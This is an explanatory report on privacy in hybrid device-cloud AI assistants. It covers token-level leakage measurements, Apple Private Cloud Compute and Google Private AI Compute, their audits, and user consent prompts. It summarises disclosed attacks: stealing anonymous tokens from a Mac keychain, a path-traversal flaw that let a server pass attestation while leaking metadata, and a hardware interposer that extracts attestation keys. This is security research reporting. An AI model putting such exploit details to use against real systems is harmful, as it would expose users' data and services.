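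The August 2026 audit by Zhang and colleagues measured leakage from both kinds of fusion with a test called DecodeLeak. They built two sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, MedPriv from medical exam questions and CommPriv from questions about everyday situations. The cloud model sees the question and four options, while the passage needed to answer stays on the device. They used GPT-5.4 to pick out the phrases in each passage that give away the answer, such as "respiratory depression", and people checked them.

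DecodeLeak first lists the 100 most likely tokens at each step and counts how many tokens from those phrases appear in the lists. The lists come from the probabilities the device uploads in cloud-side fusion, and from the cloud model's own predictions after that model receives each chosen token in edge-side fusion. DecodeLeak then gives the lists to the cloud model and prompts it to reconstruct the passage.

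On MedPriv, the lists contained 56.6 per cent of the private evidence tokens under cloud-side fusion and 43.0 per cent under edge-side fusion. The reconstructions recovered 41.1 and 39.2 per cent of the words in the passages, respectively. Matching single words is easier than recovering facts, so these figures don't mean that the cloud model learned two-fifths of each patient's history. However, a dedicated attacker might have recovered more, and the researchers did not train one.

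The edge-side score also includes words that the cloud model would have predicted anyway. At the strictest privacy setting, the pair answered only 20.2 per cent of the medical questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. DecodeLeak still counted 25.6 per cent of the evidence as exposed, but much of that probably came from the cloud model's general medical knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence, CoVeil, that balances usefulness against privacy at each step. In cloud-side fusion, it selects which probabilities to upload. In edge-side fusion, it may choose a slightly less likely token if the local model's support for the most likely one seems to come from the private passage. The table shows the share of evidence tokens exposed and answer accuracy, before and after CoVeil.

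| Questions and signal | Evidence exposed (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedPriv, uploaded probabilities | 56.6 → 13.7 | 59.6 → 59.4 |
| MedPriv, chosen tokens | 43.0 → 40.4 | 59.3 → 56.3 |
| CommPriv, uploaded probabilities | about 56 → 7.2 | 70.8 → 70.6 |
| CommPriv, chosen tokens | 36.6 → 35.5 | 70.6 → 66.9 |

CoVeil cut the exposure from uploaded probabilities by 75.7 per cent on MedPriv and 87.2 per cent on CommPriv, with almost no loss of accuracy. It barely reduced the exposure from chosen tokens, and it offers no formal guarantee for either signal.

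The large reductions overstate the protection because they count only what the device uploads. According to CoVeil's formula, the device uploads at most one probability per step, for the token that the two models would have chosen together. This produces the 75.7 per cent cut even when the weight on privacy is zero. The cloud can still see the answer, which stays almost the same. A provider that ran the edge-side analysis on that answer would still find about 43 per cent of the evidence tokens in its own model's predictions.

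### Whether any products work this way

All these measurements come from research systems. Apple and Google describe hybrid products that pass requests or text between separate models rather than combining the models' probabilities for each token.

Commercial services make this collaboration difficult. Lyu and colleagues point out that closed services generally return probabilities only for tokens their own model generates, so a device cannot get its draft scored. ADLER needs the cloud to return its top candidates and to continue from text the device supplies. Software for running open models supports this, but hosted services offer only some of the features.

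Splitting speculative decoding between a device and the cloud may not save time either. Lyu and colleagues calculate an example in which the cloud model takes 50 milliseconds per token and accepts 70 per cent of the draft tokens. The split is then faster than the cloud model alone only if the network round trip takes less than 47 milliseconds, and they assume about 60 milliseconds for a 4G connection. At 50 per cent acceptance, no connection is fast enough. In the SpecSteer experiments, the standard rule accepted only 29 to 40 per cent of tokens in personalised drafts.

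The standard version of a split system sends the user's prompt to the cloud, as Lyu and colleagues note. Developers still sometimes present these systems as private. *PipeSD* (2026), a paper on a system for speeding up device-cloud decoding, lists better data privacy among the advantages of the split.

The closest commercial feature is OpenAI's *Predicted Outputs*, which lets a developer send text that the answer will probably repeat, such as a code file that needs a small change. The model reuses the parts that match. Microsoft's *Predicted outputs* describes the same feature on Azure. The feature does not require a local model, and in OpenAI's example the file is already in the prompt, so the prediction reveals nothing new. But if a developer had a local model write a prediction that included the balance from a private bank statement, OpenAI would receive the balance even if the final answer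 left it out. OpenAI would also bill the developer for the predicted tokens that the answer did not use.

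## Private cloud systems that keep the operator from reading requests

If the tenant's device sends the facts about the child's asthma, a server has to process them in readable form. Apple, Google and Meta have each built a cloud system designed to do this without exposing the data to the company's staff. All three systems use anonymous tokens, a relay that hides the user's network address, and attestation of the servers' software.

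The first requirement in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced PCC, is stateless computation, which means PCC may use personal data only to fulfil the request it came with. Apple also requires that administrators have no special access to a running server, that attackers cannot target a particular user, and that outsiders can verify these promises.

### One request through Private Cloud Compute

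Suppose the tenant's phone has decided to send the asthma question to PCC. Dittmar and colleagues worked out the next steps from Apple's documentation and by taking apart the software on its devices, as did Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*:

1. The phone proves to Apple's Identity Service that it is a genuine, eligible device. The service knows which device is asking. It signs a Token Granting Token (TGT), a credential that lasts for several days.
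2. Through a relay, the phone presents the TGT to Apple's Token Granting Service, which signs a batch of One-Time Tokens (OTTs). A device keeps about 50 in stock, and they expire after roughly 12 hours.
3. The phone checks the attestation of a PCC server, which Apple calls a node, and encrypts the question and the TGT so that only that node can read them.
4. The phone attaches an OTT outside the encryption and sends the package through the relay. Apple's gateway checks the OTT and passes the package on, but cannot read the question.
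5. The node decrypts the question, checks the TGT, runs the model and returns the answer. It then deletes the data.

The tokens must prove that a device is eligible without revealing which device it is. Apple uses RSA blind signatures for this. The device disguises a token with a random factor, has Apple sign the disguised version, and then removes the factor. Let m be the token written as a number, r the random factor, and N, e and d the parts of Apple's signing key. Only d is secret. "Mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N.

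- The device sends m × rᵉ mod N.
- Apple raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r mod N.
- The device divides by r and keeps mᵈ mod N, a valid signature on m.

With toy values of N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7 (real keys are hundreds of digits long), a device with token 2 and random factor 5 sends the number 19. Apple returns 13, and the device removes the factor to get the signature, 29. Anyone can check this signature, because 29³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. Apple has seen 19 and 13 but not 2 or 29, so it cannot recognise the token when the device uses it.

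Blind signatures do not protect a user if the operator signs that person's tokens with a separate key, because every token signed with it would point to that person. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), Trail of Bits' 12-week security review of the system, reported 28 findings, two of which were that changing the keys for tokens or for the relay could reveal who users were.

The relay hides the phone's network address from Apple. Outside companies, including Cloudflare and Fastly, run the relay for Apple and can see the address but not the contents of the package. Apple receives the package without the address. This works as long as Apple and the relay company do not pool their records.

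Attestation lets the phone check what software will handle the question. As a node starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, and its hardware signs the fingerprint. Apple publishes the fingerprints of approved releases in a public log, and the phone sends data only to nodes whose fingerprints appear there. The signature also has to cover the node's encryption key. Otherwise an attacker could send the phone a genuine node's attestation with another machine's key, and the phone would encrypt the question for that machine.

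Once the node has decrypted the question, encryption can no longer protect it. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a computer to delete data. Deletion therefore depends on the node's software. Deletion also removes records that someone investigating a harmful answer might need.

| Promise | What it depends on | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple cannot match a token to an account | Cryptography | A separate signing key for one user |
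| Apple does not learn the network address | Cryptography, and a relay company that keeps its records to itself | Apple and the relay company sharing records |
| Only an approved node can read the request | Cryptography and hardware | Someone extracting a secret key from a chip |
| Administrators cannot look inside a running node | Hardware and software | A software bug, or a file that changes how approved software behaves |
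| The node deletes the request | Software | A logging mistake, or a release that keeps data |

### Moving Apple's software onto Google's machines

PCC's first nodes used Apple's own chips and a stripped-down version of iOS, so Apple designed both the hardware and the software. When PCC runs on Google Cloud, Apple has to protect data on hardware made by other companies.

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the main parts. Intel processors use a feature called TDX to run Apple's software in a confidential virtual machine, a software-simulated computer whose memory the host machine cannot read. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips run the model and extend this isolation to their own memory. Google's Titan chip checks that each server starts with the expected firmware and software.

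Any attestation depends on a root of trust, the component whose secret key anchors the signature. An attacker who steals that key can sign a false statement about any software. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. If an attacker had a 1 in 100 chance of breaking each one, and the two attempts were independent, the chance of breaking both would be 1 in 10,000. In practice the attempts would be partly linked, because someone who can open the server can reach both chips.

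Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. The ledger guards against tampering in the supply chain and should make it harder to use a key taken from a machine that was never part of PCC.

Apple has divided up its own software inside the virtual machine, because isolation from the host does not help if an attacker takes over that software. A separate process reads the incoming network data for each request, since attackers often use malformed data to attack servers. The software that runs the model serves many users but restarts after a short time, which limits how many requests an intruder could watch. The keys used in attestation are in another virtual machine that receives no outside input.

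If Google substituted its own software, Apple devices would not connect. Apple also commits to disclosing the firmware and the host's operating system and locking both against administrators. Confidential computing usually gives cloud customers a narrower commitment, since it treats the host as untrusted and leaves it out of the attestation.

It is less certain how much of this was working by December 2026. Apple planned a staged rollout, but neither its announcement nor the accounts by Google and NVIDIA say when every protection would be in place. Apple also promised an updated security guide and a research programme for later in the year. The Google Cloud design is well described, but there is much less independent evidence about it than about PCC on Apple's own chips.

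### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute handles features that send sensitive data to Gemini models. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a Google technical brief, describes anonymous tokens, relays run by other companies, and servers that administrators cannot log in to. The servers that receive and route requests run in trusted execution environments on AMD processors. The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which had no standard trusted execution environment. Google instead describes a "hardened" TPU platform with comparable properties. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first confidential TPU, the 8tx, appeared only in November 2026.

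Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work in 2025, including 15 on the public summary, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). They examined the architecture, the encryption, the relay, the log of approved software and the handling of crash reports. The review did not cover the AMD platform itself or the phone apps.

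They found that timing differences at the relay could reveal who sent a request under particular conditions, and rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users creates enough noise to prevent it. That is plausible at busy times, but the amount of noise depends on how many people are using the system. Other flaws they found would let an attacker block the service for legitimate users, and Google said it was fixing two of these.

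The review also shows that Google's system differs from PCC in how the phone verifies a server. An iPhone checks a PCC node's attestation against the public log. In Google's system, as NCC Group reviewed it, the phone checks that the server can use a particular secret key, and Google's internal systems decide which servers may use it. One of these systems, Borg Prime, verifies each server's attestation and issues an authorisation. Another, Keystore, holds the key and uses it only for authorised servers.

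This arrangement protects users well against a single dishonest employee, because Google has procedures to stop any one person from subverting Borg Prime or Keystore. It does not protect them from Google itself. Anderson and colleagues explain that Google could have Borg Prime authorise a modified server that copies user data to another system. The user's only remaining protection would be the hidden network address, which makes it harder to pick out one person's data.

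Anderson and colleagues argue that no practical system can entirely rule out access by the hardware's designer, who could build in a hidden way to extract data. This applies to Apple's chips and to those from Intel and NVIDIA, so NVIDIA overstates the protection when it tells users of PCC that "no one, not even the system's builders, can look at their data". In theory, a server could compute on encrypted data, or several companies could each process a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. But running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle today.

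A company can affect how likely outsiders are to notice a malicious release. Apple would have to put the release's fingerprint in its public log before any iPhone would use it, and Apple also publishes the software for inspection. In 2025 Google published only the fingerprints. An auditor can use a fingerprint to confirm that a server runs the version they examined, but not to find out what the software does.

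Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software, and that devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data. Trail of Bits lists a September 2026 review of Private AI Compute among its audits.

### A server that remembers

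Private AI Compute used to erase all context when a task ended. Google now plans to let it store information about each user, so that someone could view assembly instructions through smart glasses and pull them up later on a laptop. Google presents this as an example of what the design allows, not a product people can use yet.

Each user's stored information will be in an encrypted database, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When a model needs the information, the device will connect to a protected area of the server, which will decrypt the data in isolated memory and answer the request. It will then save any new context and encrypt everything again. Google could not read the database while the user is offline unless it obtained a key from one of the user's devices.

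Keeping a memory between requests increases what an attacker could gain from a brief break-in. If an attacker controls a server for one day and a user sends it ten requests that day, a system that keeps nothing exposes only those ten requests. With a memory, the first request could also expose context from the previous year, depending on how much of the database the server decrypts at once.

A lasting memory also makes it harder to keep users anonymous. The system has to find the right database each time, so it presumably needs an identifier that stays the same between sessions. Stored records, even if encrypted, can also be copied or seized and read later if someone obtains the keys. Neither risk applies to data that the server has deleted.

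### Tests of Apple's tokens

Dittmar and colleagues tested whether Apple's servers enforce the rules in its documentation. They extracted tokens from Macs, altered them, and sent requests to see which the servers would accept.

| Test | Result | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Use one OTT repeatedly | The servers accepted it 2 to 5 times | Someone who has copied a token and wants extra requests |
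| Combine an OTT and a TGT from different Macs | The request worked | Someone using stolen tokens |
| Blank out the TGT's signature | The request worked if the OTT was valid | Someone trying to avoid future controls on abuse |
| Examine the salt, a random value stored with each OTT | It links the OTT to a particular TGT | Someone who controls the node that processes the request |

Only the salt directly threatens users' privacy. Apple calculates a number inside each OTT, called the nonce, as follows:

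OTT nonce = SHA-256(TGT, salt)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a fingerprint. Anyone with the TGT, the salt and the OTT can repeat the calculation to confirm that the three belong together, and could then group requests from the same device, although the TGT does not reveal the owner's name. Apple gives all three only to the node that handles the request, so an attacker would have to compromise that node, and could then read the request anyway. Linking requests adds to the harm because it lets the attacker combine several anonymous requests into one person's history.

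PCC limits this harm by choosing nodes at random. In an invented example, an attacker controls one node in 1,000, and a device makes 250 requests before its TGT expires. The attacker has about a 2.6 per cent chance of receiving at least two of those requests. Random choice does not protect against an attacker who can change the software on every node.

According to Apple's source code, the salt is meant to let a node check that an OTT came from the TGT sent with it. But the test with tokens from different Macs showed that the servers do not enforce this. Apple has therefore accepted a small privacy risk for a security check it does not get.

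Zhou and colleagues found a likely explanation for the missing signature check. The published code checks the TGT, but the setting that blocks a request when this check fails is off by default. This does not explain why the servers still rejected a TGT made entirely of zeros, as Dittmar and colleagues found.

Apple acknowledged the reports from Dittmar and colleagues and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

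The same researchers also looked for signs that PCC retains information about users between requests. They sent thousands of benchmark questions without including any earlier conversation, and the answers did not depend on previous questions, as expected of a stateless system. But a server that stored questions without using them in its answers would pass the same test.

### Stealing a user's tokens

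An anonymous token works for whoever holds it. Zhou and colleagues showed this with an attack they call Serpent, tested on their own Macs running macOS 26.0. Apple kept the TGT and OTTs in the login keychain, the database where a Mac stores a user's passwords. A malicious app could request the tokens and, if the user clicked "Allow", send them to the attacker, who would install them on another Mac.

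The researchers first used up one Mac's allowance with a prompt of several million tokens of text, then requested new TGTs until Apple refused to issue any more. After they installed the stolen tokens on the blocked Mac, it could use Apple's service again. In another test, they used up the victim's allowance from the attacker's machine. The victim's Mac showed that Apple Intelligence was unavailable but did not indicate a theft.

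Serpent denies the victim access to the service and leaves Apple paying for the computing, but it does not let the attacker read the victim's requests. The theft is hard to deal with, partly because the privacy design prevents Apple from seeing which device is using a token. Users also had no way to cancel a stolen token. A thief could use up the victim's allowance, wait about a day for it to reset, and repeat this until the TGT expired.

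Apple confirmed the attack, paid a bounty and released a mitigation in macOS 26.2. The mitigation moved the tokens to a part of the keychain that only software with Apple's permission can open. Zhou and colleagues reported that an attacker with deeper control of the Mac could still get around it, for example by reading the tokens from memory. In April 2026 they wrote that Apple was working on further patches.

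Zhou and colleagues suggest a partial fix: encrypting stored tokens with the Secure Enclave, an isolated processor in Apple devices, so that only the PCC software can use them. A fuller fix would tie each token to the device's hardware without revealing to Apple which device it is.

### A flaw that attestation did not detect

In May 2026 Apple disclosed a flaw in the PCC servers. An attacker in a privileged network position might be able to leak sensitive information, according to MITRE's public catalogue of vulnerabilities (*CVE-2026-20685*, 2026). Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3.

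Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* explains how the flaw worked, based on research by the company Sentry Security. When a node starts, a program called darwin-init downloads and unpacks software packages. It did not properly check the file names inside some archives. In a file name, "../" tells a computer to move up a folder, so an archive whose file names repeated it could place files elsewhere on the node. The program runs with full privileges, and the files remained after the node finished starting.

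The researcher built an archive that contained a valid package, so that the node would start normally, and a configuration file that made a logging service send its records to the researcher's server. The records included the names of apps that sent requests, the type of work, the length of prompts and answers, and data about groups of devices. The reported list contains no text from prompts or answers. For the asthma question, an attacker might have learned that a particular app sent a prompt of a certain length.

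The node's attestation covered the approved software but not the configuration file that altered the software's behavior, so the attestation did not change. A phone would have treated the modified node as genuine. This matters more than the metadata because phones use attestation to check whether a server is safe.

To use the flaw, an attacker needed a position on the network near the servers, which a dishonest employee or an intruder in the data centre might have but an outsider on the internet would not. All the testing took place in Apple's research environment, not on live servers. Apple paid the researcher $150,000. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10 and recorded no known exploitation.

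Meta's system had related problems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input that attestation does not measure can become a vulnerability. Trail of Bits also found that nothing guaranteed Meta's attestations were recent, so an attacker might be able to present an old one for a server that had since changed. Meta patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model.

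### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments. They put a small circuit board between a server's memory and its motherboard to record the encrypted data passing between the processor and the memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always looks the same after encryption. By watching for repeated patterns while a processor used a secret key, researchers could work out the key. They extracted the keys that Intel machines use for attestation and signed false statements with them. They could also use these keys to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential chips.

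The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD replied that their technology is not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. This limit is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about hackers, but less reassuring when the aim is to protect users from the company that runs it.

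Google's system uses AMD's technology, and PCC on Google Cloud uses Intel's and NVIDIA's. Apple's second root of trust should prevent an attacker from using a stolen Intel key alone to pass off a fake server as genuine, but it would not stop someone from recording the memory traffic of a genuine server. Apple writes that it does not rely solely on confidential computing against attackers with privileged access outside the virtual machine. Until independent researchers test the servers, it is hard to judge how well the other layers would work against a device like the one used in TEE.fail.

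The TEE.fail researchers did not attack Apple's own chips. According to Zhou and colleagues, each of Apple's PCC servers has a switch that detects tampering after the factory has sealed the case. The accounting firm EY (2026) examined how Apple prepared these servers in the year to April 2026 and concluded that Apple's controls were effective. Each server must pass five checks before it receives a certificate, and several people must take part in the process.

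EY did not assess physical security at the Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC sites where Apple rents space for PCC. Apple's June announcement described Google Cloud as PCC's first move into third-party data centres, but some of the system was already in buildings that other companies guard. The difference is probably that Apple owned the machines in those buildings.

### Whether outsiders can check the software

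Dittmar and colleagues object that researchers cannot rebuild PCC's software from source code. A reproducible build would let anyone compile the published source and get exactly the same program that runs on the servers. Apple publishes the source for only some components, and its compiled programs lack the labels that would help researchers understand them. Researchers therefore cannot easily confirm that the published source matches the program in use.

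Apple publishes the compiled programs that run on its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers. It also provides a virtual research environment where researchers can run the same software and send it test requests. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple offers to consider a reward for any security issue with a significant impact on PCC.

| | PCC on Apple's chips | PCC on Google Cloud | Private AI Compute |
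|---|---|---|---|
| Server programs | Published | Publication promised in June 2026 | Fingerprints published in 2025; a fuller public record in 2026 |
| Source code | Some components | Open-source software for the host machines | Some components, including the encryption library |
| Testing by researchers | Virtual research environment | Tools and access to live servers promised | Wider access planned |
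| Outside review | EY, on preparing the hardware | Began after EY's review period | NCC Group in 2025; Trail of Bits in 2026 |

The compiled program is better evidence than the source code in one respect, because it is what the server runs. If Apple added code to copy users' questions, that code would be in a file that anyone could download and keep. But the file might be very large, and a few harmful instructions could go unnoticed for a long time. Reproducible builds would let many more people check the program, since reading source code takes far less specialised skill than analysing a compiled program.

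They would not have prevented the problems researchers have found so far. The setting that turns off the signature check is visible in the source Apple already publishes. The flaw in darwin-init was an ordinary programming mistake that a perfect copy of the program would also have contained. Sentry Security's researcher found it with tools Apple provides. Measuring configuration files as part of attestation would have done more to protect users from that flaw.

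Making the server software reproducible would also not help anyone check the phone's software. Dittmar and colleagues had to reverse-engineer closed-source programs on Macs and an iPhone to confirm that they follow the PCC protocol. An iOS update could change which servers a phone trusts, or send a copy of a question somewhere else before encrypting it for PCC, and the public log of server software would not show either change.

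## What users are told and what they can refuse

When the phone sends the question about the child's asthma to a server, the tenant could find out from a general policy, from a notice at that moment or from a record afterwards. The system could also let the tenant refuse. None of these protections guarantees the others. An assistant can log every request without ever asking permission, or ask each time and log nothing. Apple combines them differently for each destination:

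| Destination | Policy | Notice at the time | Way to refuse | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCC | Requests "may" go to the server | None described | No local-only setting described | Exportable report, once the user turns it on |
| ChatGPT, through Apple's extension | Lists the data sent and the terms | Siri asks first, or the user asks for ChatGPT | Leave the extension off, or decline | The same report |
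| OpenAI and Google Cloud features in Apple Creator Studio | Lists the data sent and the terms | A label on the feature; a prompt for some Google Cloud features | Go without the feature | Not among the requests Apple lists for the report |
| An outside model in another developer's app | The app's privacy policy and App Store label | Apple's rules require permission | Depends on the app | Depends on the app |

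### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's policy uses the word "may," so the tenant can't tell from it what will happen to a particular email. Dittmar and colleagues found no option to use only local models. They tested versions that predate iOS 27, but Apple's September 2026 notice doesn't mention such an option either. The tenant can avoid the features known to use PCC, or turn off Apple Intelligence and also lose the features that run entirely on the phone.

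Many users will never have chosen to turn on Apple Intelligence. According to Knodel and colleagues, it was off by default in its first release, iOS 18.1, but on by default by iOS 18.3.

Apple describes one alert for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which appears when the phone withholds a request because the public log of server software is inconsistent. Users see no such alert when the phone sends a request to the cloud as usual.

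The record is a file called the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report. The user turns on logging in the privacy settings, chooses how long a period to cover and later exports the file. It shows requests that PCC processed, including those from an Apple Watch, and requests to extensions such as ChatGPT. Users can't look up requests made while logging was off. Apple warns that recent requests may be missing if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled.

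An empty report does not prove that nothing left the phone. Apple's description mentions only PCC and extensions, so the report would presumably omit web searches and the traffic to Siri's older servers that AppleStorm revealed. But it lets an ordinary user repeat part of Dittmar and colleagues' experiment without special tools. The tenant could turn on logging, summarise a harmless email and check whether the request appears. Repeating this after an update would show whether that feature had moved to the server, although one result can't rule out that the router treats longer emails differently.

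### The ChatGPT extension

Apple gives users much more control over requests to ChatGPT. Under the December 2025 terms in Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, the extension is off until the user enables it. If the user then asks for ChatGPT by name, as in "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem", Siri sends the request directly. Otherwise, Siri analyses the request and, if ChatGPT might help, asks the user whether to use it. Users choose separately whether to use ChatGPT in Writing Tools and in visual intelligence, which answers questions about images.

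Those terms also let users turn off Siri's confirmation question, but Apple removed this option for people who use the new Siri. According to Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*, a guide for macOS 27, these users must ask for ChatGPT before any prompt, photo or file is sent to it. This moves the decision to escalate from the software to the user. Parents can block the extension through Screen Time.

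The data sent to OpenAI includes the request, any attachments, the time zone, country, device type, language, and the feature in use. Apple hides the user's IP address from OpenAI but provides an approximate location based on it, partly to help prevent fraud.

If the user has not signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not train on the request and must not store it unless the law requires it to. If the user has signed in, their ChatGPT settings and OpenAI's ordinary policies apply, and OpenAI may keep the request, the attachments and the session history and train its models on them. Knodel and colleagues found that ChatGPT accounts allowed training by default.

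Suppose two tenants each ask ChatGPT about the same inspection report through Siri, and only one has signed in to ChatGPT. The signed-out tenant's copy should be deleted after the answer, while the signed-in tenant's may stay in a chat history and become training data. A user who starts under the stricter terms can also lose them later. According to OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations*, written for iOS 18, the company's ordinary privacy policy applies once someone continues the conversation in the ChatGPT app or on its website. Signed-in users can turn off training or use a temporary chat, but those settings are in ChatGPT, not in Siri.

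### The Google Cloud prompt of July 2026

In early July 2026, 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* reported a new permission prompt in iOS. It appeared when people generated shapes in Apple's office apps on iOS 26 or used similar tools in Freeform, a whiteboard app, on the iOS 27 beta. Cult of Mac's *Apple just added a Google Cloud warning for your iPhone's AI features* reported that image generation in apps such as Pages also triggers the prompt. Users can give permission once or always allow it.

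The two outlets disagree about what the prompt means. 9to5Mac connects it with PCC's expansion to Google Cloud. Cult of Mac says these few features run on Google's servers under a separate arrangement, and that the prompt has nothing to do with PCC or the new Siri.

Apple's terms fit Cult of Mac's account better. *Pages & Privacy*, dated November 2026, describes these features under the heading "Send Content to Third Parties" and treats Google Cloud the same way as OpenAI. Google receives the request and any attached content, and must not train on it or store it unless the law requires storage. *Motion & Privacy* sets the same terms for a video app. A ban on training and storage matters most when the recipient can read the data, whereas PCC's shielding is supposed to prevent Google from reading any of it.

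A request can therefore reach Google's machines in two ways. A request to create a shape for a Pages document goes to Google as an outside service, and the user is asked first. A difficult Siri request can go to PCC in Google Cloud, and Apple describes no prompt for that. Someone who saw the prompt in July might reasonably, but wrongly, assume that the phone always asks before sending data to Google's machines.

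Apple does not explain in these documents why one transfer needs permission and the other does not, but its executives' comments suggest a reason. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Sebastien Marineau-Mes, a senior member of Apple's AI team, as saying that Apple devices can communicate only with software "signed by Apple". On this view, PCC is an extension of the phone wherever the server is, so the user needs to decide only when another company takes charge of the data.

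This reasoning holds only as far as the shielding works. The flaw Sentry Security reported could let a PCC node pass attestation while sending metadata elsewhere. A journalist protecting a source might accept a worse summary to avoid even a small risk of this, but Apple provides no setting for that choice.

Apple has also sent its own servers data that it could read, such as the dictated WhatsApp messages EFF describes, without asking users first. Whether it asks therefore seems to depend on whether another company receives the data, not on whether anyone can read it.

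### Other developers' apps

Apple imposes a similar rule on developers. According to Cult of Mac, App Store guideline 5.1.2(i) now requires an app to disclose when it shares personal data with "third-party AI" and to get explicit permission first. The quoted wording does not specify how often the app must ask. One tap when the tenant first opens the app might count as permission for every later escalation, even if the developer then lowers the threshold for using the cloud.

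Developers also have to explain to users that protection differs between models. In the *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, Apple's engineers said that PCC's guarantees do not apply when an app sends data to a provider such as Anthropic or Google. The developer should disclose that processing and must not promise PCC-level protection for it. If the developer later switches models, users learn of the change only if the developer updates the disclosure.

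Before downloading an app, users can check its App Store privacy label to see what data it collects. But the engineers explained that Apple treats data differently if another company processes it only for the developer and doesn't keep it or use it for its own purposes. An app might therefore routinely send text to a cloud model without listing that text as collected, so its absence from the label doesn't mean the text stays on the device.

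At least one developer has asked how to describe a mixture of local and cloud AI on these labels. In the forum thread *Privacy, personalization, and App Store expectations*, Apple told the developer to ask in a different forum.

On Android, the app developer chooses the fallback setting in Google's hybrid interface, so users can't insist on the local model unless the app offers its own switch.

### What people understand

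A notice works only if people understand it. For *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues interviewed five people aged 62 to 85 during the COVID-19 pandemic. All five had used an Amazon Echo at home for at least five weeks. The researchers made cards that each named a sender, a recipient, a type of data or a condition, and asked whether particular combinations were appropriate.

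None of the five participants thought of Amazon employees as people who might develop or monitor the assistant. Most knew Amazon as a shop or a delivery service. They also tended to treat the assistant and the services behind it as one thing. One blamed the assistant when it failed to play a song, although the limit came from her free Spotify plan. Someone who doesn't distinguish the device from the companies behind it may learn little from a prompt that names one of those companies.

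The cards helped people form opinions. One woman said at first that she didn't care who knew what she was doing, then objected to most of the transfers on the cards. All five participants would share their health questionnaire answers with their doctor, but none would share them with an Amazon employee or contractor. Four accepted that Amazon's staff might receive their questions to the assistant. Their objections depended on who received which data, so they could not have expressed their wishes with a single "allow cloud processing" switch.

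Making these judgements tired the participants. One called the session "worse than going to school", and another needed a second call to finish. Cuadra and colleagues conclude that giving users full control over every transfer is impractical and that systems should meet people's expectations by default. The interviews show how much explanation people can need to give an informed answer. They don't establish how common these misunderstandings are, because there were only five participants and the researchers deliberately recruited people from groups that use less technology.

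A much larger survey asked directly about where speech is processed. Bozkir and Kasneci (2025), in *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents*, analysed answers from 1,036 people in Germany about voice assistants in virtual- and mixed-reality headsets. They assigned each participant at random to be told that the assistant processed speech on the headset, on the participant's own server or in the provider's cloud. Participants then rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5.

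| Average score | On the device | Own server | Provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy concern | 3.64 | 3.67 | 3.76 |
| Trust | 2.67 | 2.68 | 2.61 |
| Intention to use | 2.81 | 2.89 | 2.77 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Bozkir and Kasneci had expected people to be less willing to accept the cloud version. They suggest that services such as ChatGPT may have made cloud processing familiar, or that people feel "digital resignation", the sense that they have already lost control of their data.

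People may still have a preference despite this result, because each participant read about only one location and could not compare them. A person may rate two products similarly when seeing them separately and still choose the local one when offered both. The test could also have missed small differences. If the three groups were about equal in size, the true gap in privacy concern between device and cloud could be anywhere from roughly zero to a quarter of a point. The participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and nearly all had used generative AI.

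Bozkir and Kasneci link their finding to earlier research on smart glasses, in which people worried more about other humans seeing their data than about which computer processed it. If that holds for phones, "Google can read this" would be a more useful notice than "this will use the cloud".

Neither study gave people an assistant that switches between local and cloud models, so neither tested whether users notice escalation. Researchers could test this directly by having people use such an assistant for a week, asking them which requests had left the device, and comparing their answers with the log.

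### When to ask

A prompt at the moment of escalation lets the tenant decide about the actual email rather than a hypothetical one months earlier. It also makes changes visible to outsiders. Journalists learned of the new Google Cloud features in July because a prompt appeared on screen. The 2025 division of features between Macs and PCC became known only after researchers recorded what each feature did.

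Asking the user before every escalation would soon become a nuisance. In the earlier example, 150 of 1,000 requests escalate and only 45 of those are sensitive, so 105 of the prompts would interrupt the user over requests that aren't private. People who press "Allow" 105 times for recipes and spreadsheets may press it again for the asthma question without reading the prompt. "Always allow" stops the interruptions, but it applies a decision about one request to all later ones.

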